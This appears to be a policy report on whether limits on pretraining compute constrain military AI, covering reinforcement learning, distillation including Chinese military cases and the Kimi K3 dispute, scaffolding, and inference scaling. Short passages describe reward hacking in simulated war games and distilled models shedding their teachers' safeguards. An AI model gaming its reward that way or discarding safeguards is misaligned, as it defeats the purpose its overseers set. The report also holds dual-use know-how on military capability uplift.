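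Partial credit can also teach the wrong lesson. If a simulated convoy earns points whenever it gets closer to a bridge, the model may learn to drive back and forth collecting points. Sun and colleagues avoided this kind of trap by returning to pass/fail scores. Another remedy, which *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) uses, adds this amount to the ordinary reward at each step:

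γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is a score for how promising a situation is, s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A convoy that turns back loses the credit it had gained, so driving in circles earns nothing. Under mild conditions, the extra reward does not change the best overall strategy.

That only helps if the ordinary reward is right. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making, warns that a system trained only to maximise enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the mistakes of wars of attrition. A planning model could become extremely good at winning in the simulator and still give bad advice in a real war.

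No reliable published result seems to show that RL on a war game or mission-planning task has made a language model better at it. Most published work uses language models without further training. COA-GPT, which drafts courses of action for commanders, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests off-the-shelf models in simulated conflicts and contrasts this with earlier research on RL-trained models that played a version of the board game Diplomacy. The combat-game project used RL to train a separate program to control the characters, while a language model without further training chose their strategy. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a war-game agent used fixed rules to turn goals generated by a language model into plans, and the results suggested that the model's strategic reasoning was at an early stage.

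The simulators are part of the problem. *IFPV* (2026), a system for generating and checking operational plans, finds that many war-game projects focus on broad narrative and strategy and give little attention to movement and weapons. Some use language models as players or judges with no close link to a detailed simulation. If another language model judges the plans, RL will reward plans that the judge rates highly, whether or not they would work.

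Armed forces may have done better work in secret, and they already own detailed simulators for training pilots and staff. If an army can connect a simulator to a model that occasionally succeeds, the experiments suggest that RL could make the model much more reliable without new pretraining. Controlling pretraining would still matter for tasks on which every available base model fails completely and nobody can find a useful way to reward partial success, because an army would have to wait for a better base model.

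## Can distillation carry capability past a gate?

If an army's model never succeeds at a task but another model can already do it, the army can train its model on the other's answers instead of waiting for a better base model. This is called distillation. Unlike reinforcement learning (RL), it doesn't require the model to find a right answer by itself first. If a small model can learn most of what a large one can do, a rule that limits the size of an army's base model may not limit the army much.

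### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A student model can learn either from the probabilities a teacher model gives each possible next token or from the text the teacher writes.

Suppose a teacher has written "the convoy should cross by the" and gives "bridge" a probability of 70%, "ford" 25% and "ferry" 5%. The student gives the same three words 50%, 10% and 40%. Developers often measure the gap with a quantity called the KL divergence:

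KL = Σ p_T(w) × ln(p_T(w) / p_S(w))

Here p_T(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w, p_S(w) is the student's, and Σ means the sum over all words. The gap is about 0.36 in this example, and it would be zero if the two models gave every word the same probability. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the gap. From this one sentence, the student learns that the ford is a reasonable second choice and that its own probability for the ferry was much too high.

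A developer who has only the teacher's text can show the student only one of these words, most likely "bridge". The student would need to see many similar sentences to learn how often "ford" is right. Text can still teach a lot when it includes the teacher's working, because the student then sees how to get from the question to the answer. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation calls this step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build.

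Only distillation from text works through a public interface, because text is what a company sends its customers. Some interfaces also return probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens, but the full list can have a hundred thousand or more entries for every token written. Comparing probabilities directly would also require the student to divide text into tokens the same way as the teacher. Companies can withhold some of the text too. OpenAI keeps its models' detailed reasoning from customers, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the company says it disrupted an effort to extract it. By contrast, anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can record every probability and every step.

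### What the student's compute leaves out

According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count the compute used to train the student but not the compute used to train the teacher and produce its answers. In 2019, DistilBERT kept about 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of its teacher's training compute, so counting only the student's compute would have captured less than a thirtieth of the total.

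With the same proportions, a modern student could fall below a threshold that its teacher exceeds. A teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be at ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but a student trained with 3% as much would use 3 × 10²⁴. The EU also counts the compute used to produce the teacher's answers, but even if that added a quarter to the student's training compute, the total would be under 4 × 10²⁴.

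Teaching a student one skill can take much less compute. Suppose a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token writes 100,000 worked answers of 5,000 tokens each. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the answers once, at six operations per parameter per token, takes about the same amount. A single A100 running at its rated speed could do both computations in about a week. The total is about a fiftieth of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the proposals, would start requiring approval.

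One teacher model can train hundreds of students, so counting the teacher's full training cost against each student would be misleading. An army that already has the teacher's answers pays nothing extra for the teacher's training. But someone had to pay for that training, and a gate could have stopped them.

### How much students gain

DistilBERT is weak evidence about present models. It was a small model for tasks such as classifying sentences, and its developers wanted to make a good model cheaper to run. An army would more often want to know whether distillation can enable a model to solve problems that it could not solve before.

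Yue and colleagues found that distilled models, unlike the RL models they tested, often solved more problems than their base models when both had many attempts (the pass@k test). One of the distilled models was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. The researchers conclude that distillation can bring in a teacher's patterns of reasoning. The absolute bound therefore fails more clearly for distillation than for RL. A distilled model can do things its base model could not, provided that another model can already do them.

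A student model may need little training material if the developer chooses it well. Cai and colleagues (2026) combined distillation with RL, using a small number of teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of each model's range. The solutions included checks of their own steps and more than one approach. The trained models solved 10.3 percentage points more of the test problems within 256 attempts than models given only ordinary RL, though combining the methods makes it hard to tell how much the solutions contributed.

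Cai and colleagues kept their distillation small-scale because full-scale distillation needs a lot of text from the teacher model, depends on the teacher's quality and can make the student model forget other skills. An army that trained a general assistant heavily on a teacher's fire plans might make it worse at writing supply reports.

Both studies used mathematics, where a developer can check a teacher's answers against known solutions and throw away the wrong ones. If a teacher writes poor battle plans that sound convincing, its student will learn to write them too, unless someone can tell good plans from bad.

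### What Chinese military researchers have published

The best public evidence that armed forces use distillation is a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries the article, which first appeared at the end of July 2026. Cheung had analysed more than 60 of the papers and shared his research with Reuters, whose reporters verified the literature and found about two dozen further cases with military links. The cases include these:

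- **Summarising code:** researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model runs entirely inside military networks.
- **Sorting text:** researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies social media posts.
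- **Seeing from a drone:** the National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video even when they lost contact with their operators.
- **Recognising targets:** the Academy of Military Sciences ran a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

The code project shows why an army might prefer a student model to its teacher. The researchers wrote that models run by outside companies were unsuitable for classified information, so they used GPT-3.5 to teach the general skill and kept the later work on their own network. According to Cheung, they found no significant difference between the teacher's and student's summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters says GPT-3.5 processed sensitive military code, which seems inconsistent with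 the researchers' warning. Reuters attributes the work to Unit 96941, which it describes as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks the researchers' unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

Cheung describes an earlier project in which researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand before training their own model. They reported that this greatly improved its performance. Because of the corrections, the model learned from people as well as from InstructGPT.

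The cases give little evidence on whether distillation can get past a gate, because the American teacher models were old or small. InstructGPT dates from January 2022 and GPT-3.5 from later that year, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family. By 2026, an army could download much stronger models and run them on its own computers. NDTV names no American teacher for the drone and target-recognition models. Researchers often shrink an image model they trained themselves, and a limit on frontier language models would not affect that work. Cheung says most of the public-security projects also seem to use Chinese teachers.

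Cheung partly answers this by pointing out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers describe experiments from 2023 and 2024 and show the least that China's military can do now. That is fair, but we can't estimate the present level from a minimum. The papers are also a selective sample, because researchers working on the most valuable systems have reasons not to publish. Cheung himself says distillation from Western models plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI.

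The Reuters article also reports that students inherit only some of a teacher's abilities and cannot reproduce the breadth of a frontier model. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, says students remain less capable than their teachers and that their owners are getting a cheaper system under local control, "not achieving independence from frontier AI". Anthropic adds that a student may lose its teacher's safeguards, which an army would probably count as an advantage. China's military also worries about distillation. In January, researchers at its Army Engineering University published a paper on the risk that rivals could reconstruct a model's abilities without its parameters, and proposed ways to hide the information that a model's answers reveal.

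### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most important recent claim about distillation concerns Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. A few days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". Fable was then one of the two strongest American models. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes the post, in which Kratsios also said that ordinary distillation to make smaller models was legitimate but that he objected to large-scale, covert copying.

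Moonshot had already denied the rumour. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said on 21 July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. He credits three techniques in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), an article in China's *National Business Daily*. The first is a training method that he says gets the benefit of twice as much data, which halves the cost of reaching a given performance. The second lets the model handle much longer inputs, and the third improves how information passes between its layers. These are the company's own claims, and a model that uses all three techniques can still be trained on another model's answers.

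Kratsios published no evidence, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. His department did not explain what the marks were, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian account of TechCrunch's reporting.

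The main independent evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that, in his statistical analysis, K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Cheung cites a similar test by a team that included academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had made it. Such answers suggest that text from Claude and OpenAI's models reached the training data. But people post chatbot answers online, so a developer can collect some unintentionally. Greenblatt's result does not show that the text came from Fable specifically, or how much it improved K3.

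The timing suggests that Fable did not contribute much to K3. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, which left Moonshot about two weeks to collect the data, train K3 and release it. An outside index had already scored Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot may have had a little longer, but not long enough to build a model of that size from Fable's answers. Nathan Lambert, whose account of post-training as extraction supports the base-model view, thinks distillation matters less as models improve, because reaching the frontier now takes RL with enormous amounts of compute. Dean Ball, a critic of K3 at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

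Older Claude models may still have helped. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. At 5,000 tokens each, they would come to 17 billion tokens, about a tenth of 1% of the 15 trillion that Caputo gives for a leading model's pretraining. That is a lot for post-training, more than thirty times as much as the 100,000 worked answers in the earlier example. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic raised its count in September to nearly 200 million exchanges across several Chinese developers. Anthropic competes with these companies and sells access to the Claude models, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked its figures.

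On this evidence, K3 probably learned something from American models, but it is a poor example of a small model overtaking a large one, because Moonshot had to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kratsios also alleged that the company had obtained Nvidia GB300 servers, which would help explain K3's capability even without distillation.

### How far a student depends on its teacher

With distillation, an army's model is limited by the best teacher model whose answers the army can get, rather than by the army's own base model. A gate's effect on the army therefore depends on how it affects that teacher.

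| What happens to the teacher | What an army can learn from | What limits the student |
|---|---|---|
| The gate prevents its training | Earlier models only | The abilities of those models, plus what RL and tools can add |
| A licensed company trains it and keeps it private | Any smaller models the company trains on it and releases | The company's choice of what to release |
| A company sells access to it | Its text | The company's control over who gets the text |
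| A company publishes its weights | Its text and its probabilities | The student's size and the army's engineers |

A gate that prevents a teacher model from being trained also limits what its student can learn. If no model can plan a complicated amphibious landing, no army can distil that skill. But the limit is not exact. Epoch AI notes that developers can combine several teachers, so a student might gain a range of skills that no single teacher had. A developer can also let an existing model spend far more compute than usual on each answer and train a student on the best results, the practice that worried Ruiloba Portilla. A gate also would not stop smaller models from catching up with the strongest models that existed when the rule took effect.

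Under a licence, the company might agree to keep its largest model private but still sell smaller models distilled from it. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models in much this way, using a larger model called Behemoth. To contain the large model's abilities, a regulator would also have to examine the models distilled from it, including any whose own training fell far below the threshold.

Where a company sells access to a teacher model, controlling the model's answers is a separate policy option, and some evidence suggests that it works. Unnamed sources told Reuters in November 2026, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was late partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new American rule on renting chips abroad also threatened the schedule, so the two causes are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings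 Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would have an effect sooner than limiting compute, because some Chinese laboratories use distillation in post-training for the models they release between flagships. He thinks limits on compute would do the most damage to the large pretraining runs behind the flagships.

Contracts are a weaker control. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. A scholar at Xiangtan University in China, cited by Cheung, argues that such terms are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects a text's expression, while distillation copies what the model can do. The scholar wants Beijing to let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even when the owners object. An American company could hardly enforce its terms against a foreign military. If it discovered the copying,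 it could close the account, but the military would keep the answers it had already collected.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't control who distills from it. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that Chinese military tenders already specify DeepSeek's models by name, and an army running such a model on its own network can record as many answers and probabilities as its chips allow. If DeepSeek's models learned partly from American ones, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences test suggests, some American capability may reach the army indirectly, without the army contacting an American company. The army would get it some months late. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in 2026, according to NDTV, compared with six to ten months for most of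 2025. Either more copying or better research by Chinese laboratories could explain the narrower gap.

A teacher model cannot pass on skills it never learned. GPT-3.5 could teach Unit 96941's model to summarise code because GPT-3.5 had seen plenty of public code in pretraining, but it could not have taught the model to recognise the radar signal of a particular foreign destroyer. For skills like that, an army still needs its own recordings, and neither a better teacher nor a stricter gate would make much difference.

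## Do tools, scaffolding and inference compute close the gap between small and large models?

An army can improve a trained model by connecting it to tools, building scaffolding around it, or using more inference compute on each answer. None of these methods needs a large training run, and on some tests they have brought small models level with much larger ones. Whether they weaken controls on pretraining depends on whether small models gain more from them than large ones do.

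### Measuring a gain in training compute

A calculator improves a model's arithmetic and a web browser improves its answers to factual questions, but raw scores on two different tests don't show which is worth more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement as the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

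1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and record its score.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The researchers searched published results for cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, and ran no experiments themselves. One such case was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. Toolformer's base model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³, so on these tests the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. The tools made no significant difference on translation.

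| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
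| LATS, a scaffold that tries, tests and revises its work | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5 and some above 20, usually using less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's shorter account of the same title, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gives a typical range of 5 to 30.

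### Why the 2023 figures are history

The survey mostly compared enhanced models with plain ones, but few people now use a plain model. Before release, developers train models to reason step by step and use tools, so an army that downloads a recent open-weight model already has much of the gain from these enhancements. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that standard tools and prompts, which everyone now uses, add less as models improve.

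The measure also has weaknesses. A high gain can mean that the enhancement is very good, or that extra pretraining hardly helps on that particular test. Estimates for Minerva, the fine-tuned mathematics model, vary widely. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple trend line to its scores, the gain from fine-tuning was about 5 on school word problems and 1,700 on a harder mathematics test. Adding a majority vote among many answers raised the second figure to 1.2 million. They call some of these estimates implausibly high. The thousandfold gain that Goemans and colleagues cite for specialised data probably comes from this case, which makes it a poor guide to the value of a classified archive.

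Other problems tend to inflate the figures. Google's largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, which made the smaller PaLM models look better by comparison than they should have. A later set of models gave much lower gains for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers also have an incentive to report the tests on which their method does best. The measure is meaningless for many agents, because a plain model can't browse the web or run code however much compute goes into its pretraining.

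Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining enhancements yields much less than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to check. An army that combined tools giving a 20-fold gain with a checker giving a 26-fold gain would therefore probably get much less than a 520-fold gain.

Eli and Joel, researchers working with the risk assessment group SaferAI, later extended the survey to estimate how fast such gains grow over time, but their estimates were very rough. They concluded that the question needs experiments, especially on how enhancements combine, and recommended testing dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on an average gain.

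For inference compute alone, Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

The 0.7 comes from earlier studies, in which ten times more inference was often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pretraining. Two other results fit it fairly well. In the survey, a small version of the programming system AlphaCode that drew a thousand times more samples beat a version with about a hundred times more training compute. Three orders of magnitude of inference therefore made up for at least two of training, a ratio of at least 0.67. Ruiloba Portilla found that making up a tenfold difference in training compute took about 14 times more tokens, a ratio of 0.86.

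### What the gains do to a gate at 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose controls stop an army from obtaining any base model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, while a rival has one with 10²⁶. Enhancements equivalent to up to 20 times more training compute could lift the army's model past the rival's unenhanced one, but the rival can use them too. Whether the rival's tenfold lead grows, shrinks or stays the same depends on how much each model gains.

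| Gain for the 10²⁵ model | Gain for the 10²⁶ model | Army's equivalent compute | Rival's equivalent compute | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10 times |
| 20 | 20 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 10 times |
| 20 | 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 20 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 40 times |

If both models gain equally, the army's model rises well past the gate but remains behind the rival's. To catch up, it would have to gain ten times as much as the rival's. It could also make up for a tenfold difference in pretraining by using about 27 times as much inference compute per answer (10^(1/0.7), by Ord's rule), provided that the rival did not do the same.

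### Small models that drew level

Goemans and colleagues give two examples of inference compute narrowing the gap. One is recursive self-aggregation, the method that Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, tested on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters. It works like this:

1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to a problem.
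2. It then writes 16 new ones. For each, it sees the problem and four of the earlier solutions, picked at random, and tries to produce a better one.
3. It repeats the second step until it has done ten rounds.
4. The program picks one of the final 16 solutions at random.

The method uses no outside checker. It raised the model's score on AIME 2025 from 43.9% to 73.2% and brought it level with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on several tests. The gains were smaller on programming problems (49.6% to 56.7%) and graduate-level knowledge questions (41.9% to 47.4%). On the knowledge questions, a simple majority vote did slightly better than the method.

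However, this comparison is between a small model using the method and two larger models without it. The method also raised the score of a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The tests differ too much to show which model gained more, but the result shows that strong models can gain too.

The method has a limit similar to the one in the reinforcement learning (RL) experiments. Over successive rounds, the success rate of a single answer approached the share of problems that at least one of the 16 answers got right, which Venkatraman and colleagues treat as an upper bound. The method thus mostly makes occasional successes dependable. It also combined badly with ordinary RL. With the method applied, the model trained with RL did worse on four of five tests than the same model without the RL training. Training the model specifically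 to combine earlier answers solved most of this problem. An army that adds up the published gains for two enhancements could therefore be wrong about whether the combination helps, as well as by how much.

The other example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which Goemans and colleagues say outperformed Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), shows that these results came from a variant called Speciale, which DeepSeek trained with looser limits on answer length. The wins were narrow and all in mathematics.

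| Test | Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Speciale's tokens, relative to Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.5 times |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.7 times |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 84.5% | 83.3% | 2.5 times |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.7% | 90.7% | 2.1 times |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.7% | 91.9% | 2.0 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 30.6% | 37.7% | 2.3 times |

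On science and expert knowledge, Speciale scored 6 or 7 points lower despite using twice as many tokens. Thinking for longer helps a model reason from facts it has, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. DeepSeek attributes its models' narrower knowledge to using less training compute, and plans to fix this by scaling up pretraining.

A search tool can supply such facts, and it helped the weaker model more on Humanity's Last Exam. Without search, the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 25.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.7%. With search, they scored 40.8% and 45.8%, so the gap shrank from 12.6 points to 5. These figures are approximate because DeepSeek did not run every model in an identical set-up. Gemini gained less because its training had already covered more of what the search would have found. But DeepSeek tested its model with a commercial search service. An army on a closed network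 would have to build its own library and search engine, and the model could find only what the army had put there.

### Where more inference stops helping

Ord warns that many methods of scaling inference reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help. He doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times more compute. Getting past a plateau takes research, which the leading laboratories were doing quickly when he wrote in 2025. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times more compute than its smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off.

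Majority voting shows how gains from inference compute can plateau. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. With a few votes, the right answer sometimes wins by luck. With thousands, the wrong one wins nearly every time. Large votes therefore solve only the problems where the right answer is already the model's most common one. *OptScale* (2025) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 70% on AIME 2024 with both 8 and 64 votes, although 64 votes used about 7.6 times as many tokens.

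If a program can pick out a right answer, a model needs only one correct attempt, but each further problem solved often takes exponentially more compute. Models can also try to improve on their earlier answers, but Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that models doing this often get stuck. The researchers tested three such methods, including recursive self-aggregation, with three models on three sets of mathematics problems and games. Within four rounds, an average of 53.8% of runs entered a group of similar answers that the model rarely left.

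Getting stuck does no harm if the model is stuck on the right answer. But in 15.4% of pairs of runs that both got stuck on the same question, one run was stuck among only wrong answers while the other had reached a right one. Escaping these traps would add an estimated 5.8 percentage points or more to accuracy.

Model size did not predict which models got stuck. With recursive self-aggregation on olympiad problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got stuck early in 88.7% of runs, compared with 60.7% for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The larger model may have settled on right answers sooner, so these figures don't show which model lost more by getting stuck.

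Rance and colleagues also found that switching between two different models during a run helps, since one model may not get stuck on the same answer as the other. Switching let the methods reach right answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than independent attempts with the same compute, and raised the benchmark score by 2.2 points. An army could do this by downloading two open-weight models, though the gain is much smaller than those in the 2023 survey.

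### Long tasks and better models

Goemans and colleagues suggest that scaffolding for long tasks may favour the stronger model, but they offer no measurement. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often benefit more. Step-by-step prompting helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a scaffold leads a model through 50 steps to map an enemy's network, and any failed step ruins the job. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p completes the job with probability p⁵⁰. If a reliable test catches each failure and the model can try each step up to three times, the probability rises to (1 − (1 − p)³)⁵⁰.

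| Success at each step | One try at each step | Up to three tries, with a reliable test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% | Almost 100% |

Without the test, the scaffold is quite useful to the stronger model but nearly useless to the weaker one. Adding the test lets the weaker model almost catch up. Ord likewise expects extra inference to help most where someone can objectively verify the solution. The calculation assumes a second try is independent of the first, which the work on stuck models calls into question. It also assumes the army can try again, but a failed step inside an enemy's network may alert the defenders.

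Scaffolding can also make a large difference to a leading model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test), which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with the second harness also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

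This result shows how much a good scaffold can add to one of the strongest models, but not how much it would add to a weak one. The second harness saves a model's earlier reasoning, which helps if the model has worked out the rules of the game. A weaker model that had misunderstood the rules would carry its mistake from one move to the next. Testing the relative bound would require running a weak model with both harnesses too.

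The nearest comparison is with another frontier model, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same kind of change for Sol. If Sol started from the 7.8% that TNW gives for it with the standard harness, tripling would take it to about 23%, a gain of about 16 points compared with Astra's 37. Astra's lead would then have grown from 55 points to about 77, even though Sol's score rose by a larger factor. This is only an illustration, because the two organisations may not have used the same set of games.

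An army could easily reproduce this scaffold. A customer of a closed model depends on the company to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, but an army that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can store everything the model writes.

### What longer thinking costs in the field

Ord points out that scaling inference moves the cost of a capable model from its developer to its user. Anyone who steals or downloads a model avoids the cost of training it but still needs compute for every answer. If each answer takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

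In the field, the main drawback is the time required. Suppose a brigade headquarters runs recursive self-aggregation with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a computer in a vehicle. The method needs 160 answers, 16 in each of ten rounds. If each answer is 5,000 tokens long and the computer generates 16 at once, each at 50 tokens a second, a round takes 100 seconds and the whole process about 17 minutes. Generating one answer at a time at that speed would take nearly four and a half hours.

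In return, the army needs much less memory. The 160 answers take about as much arithmetic as one answer of the same length from a model with 640 billion parameters, not counting the arithmetic for rereading earlier solutions. But at two bytes per parameter, the small model fits in 8 gigabytes, while the large one needs nearly 1,300, far more than a vehicle's computer is likely to have. Inference scaling therefore lets a small computer do some of the work of a large one, if the unit has enough time and electricity.

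An army can also do the heavy computing at home. It could run the model in a data centre and send the answers forward by radio, as long as the enemy doesn't jam the link. It could have the model prepare plans for likely situations before the operation starts. Or it could distil answers that took the model a long time to compute into a small model for the unit in the field. Ord notes that inference is easier than training to spread over several sites, which makes it harder for outsiders to monitor by watching large data centres.

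Tools, scaffolding and inference all need chips, and a rival with more chips can run a better model for longer on the same questions. A military with fewer chips does best when only a few questions matter, because it can concentrate its computing power on them.

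## Which military tasks need a frontier base model?

An army doesn't need a better base model for a task that a small one already does well enough. Military uses of AI range from spotting a lorry in drone footage to breaking into an enemy's network, and a limit on pretraining would affect some far more than others. This table sorts them by how much they seem to depend on the base model.

| Kind of work | What mostly limits the system now | Need for a frontier base model |
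|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and people | Suitable recordings and the size of the computer on board | Low |
| Doctrine questions and staff work | Access to the right documents | Low for most questions |
| Routine network defence | Data on normal traffic | Low |
| Attacking networks and finding unknown flaws | Skill and reliability over many steps | High |
| Planning and decision support | Nobody has measured it well | Unknown |

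Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology give the fullest public account of what one military wants from AI. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large share of them by hand. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Many requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. A company can't pretrain a large model on those terms, so it has to adapt an existing model or train a small one.

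The researchers did not count requests by task because many documents were vague or covered several tasks. So their study can't show how much the Chinese military wanted each kind of system.

### Recognising objects and people

Most of the targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking things. The Chinese military wanted software to pick out camouflaged soldiers, identify submarines by sound and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. One request for face-recognition cameras specified fewer than one false match in ten million, and up to 97% accuracy on faces turned 60 degrees away.

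Systems like these can be small because each does one job. A ship detector doesn't need to answer history questions or write code, and by 2021 a good photograph classifier cost about $5 to train. One of the requests named a convolutional neural network, a type of image-processing model older than large language models. The distilled target-recognition models that Chinese military researchers have described also ran on tactical hardware.

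For this work, a military more often lacks data. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the Georgetown researchers think China's military is short of classified images of foreign equipment and recordings of the signals that radars and weapons give off. A larger base model would not supply this data.

The computing needs can be modest too. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 to study infrared and electromagnetic signatures with DeepSeek and Qwen models of 70 and 32 billion parameters. MIRI's draft treaty would allow up to sixteen such chips outside monitored facilities.

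Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that compute thresholds target the wrong systems. They say debate about dangerous AI had focused on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while militaries were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel's military used in Gaza. All three relied on personal data, and the paper argues that the systems' errors contributed to a large number of civilian deaths. None of them is a foundation model, a general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would almost certainly have missed all three.

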